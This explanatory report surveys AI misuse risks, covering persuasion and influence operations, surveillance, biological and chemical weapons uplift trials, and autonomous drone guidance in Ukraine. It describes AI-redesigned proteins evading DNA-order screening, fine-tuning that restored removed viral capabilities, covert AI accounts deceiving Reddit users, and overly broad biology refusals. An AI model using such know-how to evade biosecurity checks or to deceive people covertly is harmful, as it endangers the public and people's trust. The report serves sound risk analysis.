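Persuasion experiments provide an audience because participants agree to take part, usually for pay. In the main experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Political scientists distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and such experiments mostly measure acceptance. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) considered both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. According to Simon, they estimated that AI persuasion would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is far smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

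Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections experimented with AI text messages but found it difficult to reach people (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would lead to 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if every one of them had the large effect seen in experiments, few votes would change.

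Tadepalli argues more broadly that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside studies. He notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated midterm advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because many other things influence elections and polling errors, and an AI-generated advertisement is not the same as a conversation with an AI. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above two on the Breakout Scale. The Russian case from October shows that operations can spread much further, although its success owed little to AI-written propaganda.

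Distrust may weaken persuasion too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK in which a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive in earlier research. People seem to become wary when they learn of the intent to persuade, rather than of the AI's involvement, and covert operations are designed to hide that intent.

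Another reason for caution is that experiments usually present one side for a few minutes, whereas voters also hear from opponents, friends and the news. If both sides use equally persuasive models, their efforts may partly cancel out, but a side without access to good models would be at a disadvantage.

People in some online spaces do pay attention to arguments, as participants in experiments do. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue with them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that objections centred on the secrecy, the invented identities and the profiling of users without their consent. Reddit banned the accounts. The case shows that AI accounts can join serious political discussions undetected, but it is weak evidence of how people who don't seek out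 opposing arguments would respond.

### Surveillance and repression

Unlike influence operations, surveillance does not need its targets to read, answer or believe anything. It used to be limited mainly by labour, because cameras record more footage than police can watch and people write more posts than censors can read. Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for similar lists, so one officer can look for a person across thousands of cameras. Data-analysis software can combine travel bookings, phone locations and police files, then flag anyone who fits a chosen pattern. Language models can translate and summarise what people write online.

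Face recognition can move easily from consumers to the police. The Russian company NtechLab became known for FindFace, an app that matched a photograph of a stranger to a social media profile, and later supplied face recognition for Moscow's cameras. Police who use that system, even against a peaceful protester, are not misusing it by the maker's standard.

One such protester was Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the protest on Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition to identify and find him, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

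The best evidence of a wider effect comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchases of face recognition systems. It found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including for commercial customers. Repression and civilian innovation can therefore reinforce each other, which makes it harder for a government or company to support one without the other.

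Language models are a newer part of this work, and their effect is less clear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and others considered "high-risk". The request does not show whether anyone built the system.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The reports described a campaign against dissidents in China and abroad that involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. The tactics included filing false complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forging documents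 and impersonating US officials to intimidate critics.

OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these tactics, so the user probably did not invent the campaign. But most of the details come from the user's reports, and nobody knows how many critics the campaign silenced or how much AI contributed. Developers also have limited control over such operations. When the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan one against Japan's prime minister, it refused, but later reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without it.

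Democracies also face questions about surveillance, and the US government and AI developers have clashed over limits on its domestic use. A government that already holds its citizens' travel, tax and phone records can search them without persuading anyone to start a conversation. The only other thing it needs is search software, which companies already sell for ordinary business use.

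## Does AI bring biological and chemical weapons within reach of more people?

AI makes beginners much better at biology tasks done on a computer, but in the largest trial in a real laboratory, it did not significantly increase the number who completed the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held its participants back. Most research is about biology, so there is less evidence on chemical weapons.

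An attacker needs more than knowledge. Someone has to want such a weapon, choose or design a pathogen or chemical, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent, and deliver it in a form that still causes harm. AI could make some of these steps easier and leave the rest as hard as before.

### Two kinds of tool

SIPRI lists two separate risks: someone could use a chatbot as a tutor in weapon design, or repurpose a biological design tool to develop pathogens. The language model behind a chatbot can explain, plan and troubleshoot, whereas a biological design tool is a specialised model, trained on data such as protein structures or DNA, that proposes new molecules, proteins or genomes.

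| Obstacle | Language models | Design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Explain published work and answer follow-up questions | Little help to a beginner |
| Planning and troubleshooting | Draft plans and suggest why an experiment failed | Little help |
| Design | Can run design software for the user | Propose candidates that no one has made before |
| Materials and equipment | Can say what a project needs, but cannot supply it | No help |
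| Hands-on skill | Give advice, which the user still has to carry out | No help |
| Production and delivery | Help with plans, often with serious errors | Little help |
| Intent | Do not supply a motive | Do not supply a motive |

Language models might increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while design tools might increase the harm that an already skilled group could do. This distinction is becoming less clear as AI agents learn to use specialised software. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on computer-based biology tasks, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot successfully used to join pieces of DNA. Robots could eventually replace some hands-on skill, though an attacker would still need the robot and the materials.

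### What design tools have produced

The best-known warning about design tools is *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), in which Urbina and colleagues took a model that normally avoided toxic molecules and made it search for them. The model's 40,000 candidates included both known chemical weapons and new molecules, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026).

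The researchers did not make any of the molecules. A chemist would still have to find out which ones were as toxic as predicted, stable enough to use and possible to make from obtainable ingredients. An attacker also has no obvious need for a new chemical weapon, since several are already known. The experiment is better evidence that a safety feature can be easy to reverse than that AI makes chemical weapons easier to develop.

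Researchers have gone further with biological design, building and testing some of the results. They used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. But Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then validated in a laboratory. To cause mass harm, a new pathogen would need several properties at once, such as the ability to multiply in people, spread between them and evade their immune systems.

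Evo 2's developers tried to limit misuse by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. Many design tools are also freely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.

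A digital design becomes a physical threat only when someone makes the DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which compare orders with known dangerous sequences, although laws differ on whether they must. AI could undermine this check by designing a sequence that works like a dangerous one but doesn't resemble it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern and ran the results through several companies' screening software. Many got through. After the developers updated the software, it caught most, but not all, of the designs that seemed likely to work.

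The study was done entirely on computers, so it could not show which redesigned proteins would have been harmful. It did show that a screening system can fall behind design tools, and that its developers can fix much of the weakness if someone finds it before an attacker does.

### From written plans to the laboratory

Early trials found that language models gave people little extra help in planning biological attacks, though these results are now mainly of historical interest. In a red-team study published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, 36 people played the part of attackers and planned hypothetical biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts judged the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to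 help. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild improvement, which was also not statistically significant.

Newer models greatly improve novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for written tests, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for longer tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices did not always recognise a good answer.

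The main test of whether this ability carries over to physical work is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic code. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which materials to request.

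Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who used the internet without AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached each of 21 of them.

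This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have been a slight disadvantage or a substantial benefit, but a transformative effect from those models is unlikely. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend.

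The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they completed the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. Even those who completed all the core tasks had not shown that they could set up a laboratory or make a dangerous virus by themselves.

### Why the tests disagree

Active Site ran its trial because models had begun to beat experts on written questions, and nobody knew whether that ability would help a beginner in the lab. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts write such questions and include the relevant details in the correct technical terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not notice when the model's answer is wrong.

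Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Inexperience with the models may also have contributed, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, the only task on which the researchers could test this.

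Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, held participants back. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the harder tasks, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step that required only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed during the laboratory work.

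However, many of those 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate for the physical part of the task was therefore as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied. The higher figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with better advice, because people who made the right choice may also have been more capable in the laboratory. But the result means that a better model could have removed part of the barrier without improving anyone's manual skill.

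Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so the trial's result is already dated. The trial ended in August 2025, two weeks after participants received GPT-5, and the paper appeared in February 2026. A developer can repeat a written test within days of finishing a new model. A laboratory trial is more realistic, but it takes months, and people may have stopped using the models it tested by the time it is published. A null result from 2025 offers some reassurance about the models of that year, but it is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model released at the end of 2026.

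### What developers report about their latest models

AI companies usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing its abilities, testing and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain biological or chemical weapons. It therefore released the model under stricter protections known as ASL-3. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies acted because they could not show that the protections were unnecessary, a standard that requires less evidence than showing that a model is dangerous.

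Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use known types of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 but treats it as having reached CB-1, while acknowledging that this is hard to establish with full confidence.

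The tests behind these decisions gave mixed results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test, compared with an average of 0.22 for experts, and it passed Anthropic's threshold for concern on two long planning tasks. In another test, it had to design DNA orders that would get past screening and still produce a working virus. It met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, and Anthropic doubts that even a good score would mean the designs were biologically viable.

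Anthropic also asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. None of the specialists rated it equal to a world-leading expert. The model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, which is consistent with the laboratory trial.

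A defensive exercise gave more reason for concern. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had to devise a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the others'. With only five teams the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that the model can make up for a good deal of missing expertise when the task is to write a plan.

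Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's estimate that the work teams produced with the model in a 16-hour exercise would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have changed it. The objection is fair, because without a stated test the company can only judge each model case by case.

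The protections also hinder ordinary science. Anthropic launched Fable 5, its general-access model, with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like normal research. In August 2026 it reduced those blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Biomedical researchers can apply to use Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

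Other developers have reached more reassuring conclusions from less evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither offered material help. But the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a sensible way to assess whether releasing Beam adds to the existing risk, but it is much less useful for measuring how far either model improves on an internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

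### The dispute over what stops attackers

AI researchers tend to worry that expert knowledge is becoming available to everyone, whereas many biosecurity specialists think past weapons programmes failed for reasons other than a lack of expertise. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that well-funded state programmes struggled because of bad management, secrecy and the difficulty of passing practical know-how between teams. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. The historical record is less reassuring about chemical weapons, since the cult's 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

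Much of the argument is about tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term covers very different abilities. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. All three are SecureBio scientists with laboratory experience, so the disagreement is not simply between AI researchers and biologists.

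The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells without a teacher, which supports Jia and colleagues, since the researchers had expected the task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis that found current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus from purchased DNA. This is a real change from the models in the trial, but the analysis does not show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully.

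History is also an imperfect guide because past programmes had no AI system that could answer questions at any hour and analyse a photograph of a failed experiment. AI may help less with problems such as secrecy, mistrust and poor leadership, which hampered large organisations in particular. A small group might avoid some of those problems, but it would have fewer people and less equipment. Quite a few scientists still consider existing controls sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*.

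The focus on novices may be misleading. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mainly information, while organised groups can combine it with skills and facilities they already have. States may gain less proportionally, but a modest improvement could matter more in a programme that already has specialists and advanced laboratories. Trained insiders are a particular problem because they may already have permission to use the materials and the models.

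The cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that the company considered risky enough to block. It is hard to judge the scientists' intent from their requests, because a scientist studying how a disease spreads may ask the same questions as one who wants to spread it.

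## How do commercial drones and civilian software become weapons?

Someone who wants an armed drone can start with one from a shop, whereas a would-be biological attacker has to obtain and handle dangerous materials. The software that steadies a drone, navigates and follows a cyclist needs little change for military use. In Ukraine, such software can now finish an attack after the pilot loses contact with the drone. There is good evidence that this works, but the main figures on how well come from interviews, partly with companies that sell the systems. Armed groups and criminals have used commercial drones for about a decade. In the best-known cases, a person flew the drone and the damage was limited.

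### Four civilian functions

A small drone with four rotors needs constant correction to stay balanced. Its autopilot measures tilt and rotation many times a second and adjusts the speed of each motor. Manufacturers developed this stabilization so that photographers could hold a steady shot and beginners could fly without crashing. On an armed drone, the same autopilot lets a soldier with little training keep the drone hovering over a trench to watch it or drop a grenade.

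Ukrainian soldiers call the Mavic, a DJI camera drone, the "iPhone of drones" because it is so easy to fly, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, wrote this study in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. First-person-view (FPV) drones are harder to fly. The pilot steers using video from the drone's camera and, in an attack, usually crashes the drone into the target.

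Drones normally work out their position from satellite signals such as GPS, which are unreliable indoors, under bridges and between tall buildings. Engineers therefore developed camera navigation, in which software measures how features of the scene shift between frames, combines this with readings from motion sensors, and calculates how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up, so some systems also compare the camera's view with stored satellite images. Camera navigation also keeps an armed drone on course where the enemy is jamming satellite signals. The American company Skydio had a version that worked only below 30 metres, because the camera could not pick out enough detail from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres, which made the system much more useful for reconnaissance.

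Object detection software finds and categorises objects in an image. A neural network learns to do this from pictures that people have labelled, then draws a box around each car, person or animal it recognises. Civilians use it to count livestock or search for missing hikers. Military versions recognise tanks, artillery and trucks, and the boxes help operators notice targets in poor footage. CSIS reports that the range of recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. One Ukrainian company, ZIR System, used publicly available data to train its software to recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry, but recognising a minivan does not show who is inside.

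Tracking software can follow a chosen object without identifying it. The user marks something on the screen, and the tracker searches each new frame for whatever best matches it. Skydio first developed tracking for consumer drones in 2014, and people used it to film athletes. An armed drone has to approach the object it tracks instead of keeping its distance, but that change is probably small compared with the work of making the tracker reliable.

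The makers of civilian technology agree to many of its military uses, so those uses are not misuse. Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mainly for reconnaissance. Respeecher, a start-up that made synthetic voices for Hollywood productions, helped develop software that recognises incoming drones and missiles by their sound. Yaroslav Azhnyuk started a company that sells AI cameras for watching pets, then turned to making armed drones after Russia's 2022 invasion, as NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) recounts.

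### Why armed forces want software to finish the flight

Most pilots control their drones by radio. A jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the same frequencies, which blocks the pilot's commands and the drone's video. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a drone often loses contact just before it would hit. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even with a good connection, a delay of two or three seconds can make it very hard to hit a moving vehicle.

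If the pilot marks the target before the drone reaches the jammed area, onboard software can fly the rest of the way. The Ukrainian military calls this last-mile navigation, although it often covers much less than a mile. The software also reduces the need for training, which helps an army that is short of people. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice.

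Some drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that these drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it lets a person stay in control until impact. Even if tracking software disappeared, jammers would still offer less protection than they did earlier in the war.

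### One strike, step by step

The case below combines two demonstrations by Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, one for CSIS and one for NPR, with CSIS's description of the effects of jamming. In it, an operator picks a vehicle on a screen, a jammer cuts the link to the drone, and the drone follows the vehicle and strikes it.

| Stage | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
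| Approach | Steers the drone to the area, using its camera | Helps keep the drone stable |
| Search | Looks for a target on the screen | In some systems, draws boxes around possible vehicles |
| Choice | Decides to attack one particular vehicle and marks it | Locks on to the marked vehicle |
| Handover | Lets go of the controls, but can still make small corrections | Steers towards the vehicle and follows its movements |
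| Jamming | Loses the picture and can no longer correct or cancel the attack | Continues tracking with the drone's own camera and computer |
| Strike | Has no further part | Flies the drone into the vehicle |

The Fourth Law's software steers the drone for the last 500 metres, which would take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres per hour. If a bus pulled up beside the target vehicle in that time, an operator who had lost the link would not see it and could not call off the attack. The tracker might also lose the vehicle behind a building and lock on to a similar one. But a person, not the software, chose the target while looking at it, and engineers and lawyers disagree about whether the drone still counts as autonomous.

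### How much the software improves the odds

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold increase, although those ranges allow for an increase of 3.5 to 8 times. The benefit is smaller for highly skilled operators, who typically succeed 30–50% of the time without such help. The software would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7.

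Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the main figures, so they are unlikely to be one company's invention. But the study includes no strike records that outsiders could use to check them, and some of the interviewees sell these systems. Soldiers may also have saved the new drones for large targets in the open, which would make the software look better than it is. Operators count a strike as successful if it lands within what they consider a reasonable distance of the aiming point. The software can usually get a drone to a tank, but the drone may not hit a part vulnerable enough to destroy the tank.

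The study also reports that an attack now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This roughly follows from the hit rates, so it is not really separate evidence. An attacker needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

The savings can be large because the added equipment is cheap. The Fourth Law's module costs around $50 to $100. If an $800 drone hits its target 15% of the time, each hit would cost about $5,300. Adding a $100 module that raised the success rate to 75% would reduce the cost per hit to $1,200, including the modules. A skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time without the module would spend $2,000 per hit, so an army with many such pilots would save much less.

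### The airfield strikes of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. The operation, known as Spider's Web, relied on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and hobby aircraft that dates from 2007. Winberg, writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, notes that ArduPilot's interface is clearly visible in videos of the attack. Chris Anderson, one of its creators, said he had launched the software from his basement 18 years earlier, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

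ArduPilot did much the same job as it does for hobbyists. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that people outside Russia controlled the drones through Russian mobile networks, while the autopilot kept each one stable despite connection delays. ArduPilot could also keep a drone on its path without continuous commands, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). But operators steered the drones towards fuel tanks and other weak points, the Center for European Policy Analysis reports.

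It is less clear whether AI helped them aim. Ukrainian planners reportedly trained software on old Soviet bombers in museums so that it could recognise the aircraft's weak points. CSIS thought such software probably assisted the pilots, but knew of no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted autonomous strike. Although the operation is good evidence of what a free autopilot can contribute to an attack, it therefore provides little evidence about autonomous targeting.

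Estimates of the damage also vary. The Express Tribune's *Untangling the Spider’s Web of Ukraine* reports that Ukraine claimed to have struck 41 aircraft, while Russia acknowledged damage in only two regions. An opinion article by Bilal (2025) gives a lower reported figure of 12 bombers and two radar planes destroyed. The figures may differ partly because Russia could repair some of the aircraft that drones hit. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an independent analysis that includes satellite imagery, found that the attack damaged and destroyed aircraft at four bases and that a planned strike on a fifth failed.

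### Deployment in late 2026

Drones now dominate the fighting in Ukraine, but this does not show how widely AI is used there. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, said drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes. That figure includes drones that a person flies until impact. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The share has probably grown since, but there is no good public estimate of how many strikes software now completes.

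NPR reported in October 2026 that dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's autonomous drone, and that Russia was also deploying AI-enabled drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines the Russian effort. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. That would require much more autonomy than finishing an attack on a vehicle that a person has marked, but the claim comes from Russia's opponent in the war.

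Manufacturers' claims about performance also need checking. In early 2025, manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, could strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour, and that ZIR's software could do so at up to 64. But that September, *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that the country's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Both accounts could be true if the systems worked in tests but were unreliable at the front.

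The October 2026 demonstration provides some independent confirmation. NPR's reporter watched a pilot select a moving car and let go of the controls, and the drone then flew itself to the car. But this was at a test site, a company employee was driving the car, and the report does not mention any jamming. The company also says its drones are hard to jam and that safeguards keep them from going rogue, but the demonstration did not test either claim. Azhnyuk's remark that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective" far exceeds anything in the CSIS figures.

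The Ukrainian news report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (УНН, September 2026) concluded that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has cautioned that AI may take the leading role in combat decisions as early as 2027.

### Armed groups and criminals

The Islamic State was the first armed group to use commercial drones as weapons on a large scale. In October 2016, one of its drones exploded in northern Iraq and killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it. During the battle for Mosul, the group's fighters dropped small bombs from hovering drones. The head of US Special Operations Command later described a day when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. The drones slowed the Iraqi forces but did not prevent them from taking the city in July 2017.

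In August 2018, two DJI drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. Officials said the explosions injured seven soldiers, but Maduro was unharmed. Mexican drug cartels have also dropped explosives from drones. One attack in the state of Michoacán injured two police officers in April 2021, and the tactic later became common in the cartels' fights with each other and with the security forces.

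These attackers benefited from stabilised flight and good cameras, but there is no public evidence that software tracked or struck targets for them. Small drones carry little explosive, so one drone usually does limited damage unless it hits something vulnerable. They can still frighten people, interrupt military operations and force governments to spend heavily on protection.

An armed group could download the autopilot used in Spider's Web in minutes, but it would find the rest of the operation much harder to copy. Spider's Web reportedly took more than 18 months to plan, and a national security service ran it. CSIS attributes its success more to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics than to new technology. After the operation, Michael Horowitz argued in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that almost any state or militant group could now carry out cheap precision strikes.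 This is plausible for a single attack on an unprotected target, but less so for an operation like Spider's Web.

Last-mile software would help these groups most against well-guarded targets, because security forces often rely on jammers. It would also let them attack without a skilled pilot. But they would still need explosives and information about the target, and they would have to adapt the software to their own drones. Adapting ZIR's software to a new type of drone can take several weeks to a month, according to CSIS.

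### Why manufacturers' restrictions have held so poorly

DJI restated its opposition to the combat use of its drones in November 2022, nine months into the war in Ukraine, where both sides were using them heavily. SIPRI compares DJI's position to Toyota's about a decade ago, when the Islamic State favoured the company's pick-up trucks. A drone maker has somewhat more control than a truck maker, because it can build limits into the software and change them later. In 2017 DJI added large parts of Iraq and Syria to the areas where its software blocks flights, and in April 2022 it suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine.

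Suspending sales did not stop the supply, because small drones are easy to resell. Volunteers and traders bought them in other countries and took them to the front.

Blocking flights by location affects everyone in the area. In March 2022, the Ukrainian government asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its products. The company replied that it could block flights over Ukraine, but the block would apply to all DJI drones there. That would have grounded Ukrainian forces' drones too. Users can also get around such limits with modified software, and a drone that stays offline does not receive new restrictions. In January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, and said this matched regulators' view that the operator is responsible.

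It is also hard to block dangerous uses without blocking ordinary ones. Unlike a company that hosts a chatbot, a drone maker usually cannot see what its customers are doing, and the commands for hovering are the same over a trench or a wedding.

Even perfect control over DJI's products would now leave most of the problem unsolved, because Ukrainian manufacturers produced 96.2% of the drones that Ukraine's forces used in 2024, according to CSIS. Governments can restrict drone parts, as China has done with exports to Ukraine, but free software is harder to control. Under ArduPilot's code of conduct, its developers must not knowingly help anyone turn the software into a weapon, but anyone else can download and alter the code without their permission.

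## Has AI made these threats worse than they would otherwise be?

AI has probably made cyberattacks worse, although nobody has measured by how much. The case is weaker for influence operations, where AI clearly saves work but it is unclear whether it has changed many minds. It is also weaker for biological weapons, where the largest laboratory trial was too small to be conclusive. These judgements are about marginal risk, the harm AI adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, existing tools or hired help, after accounting for defences.

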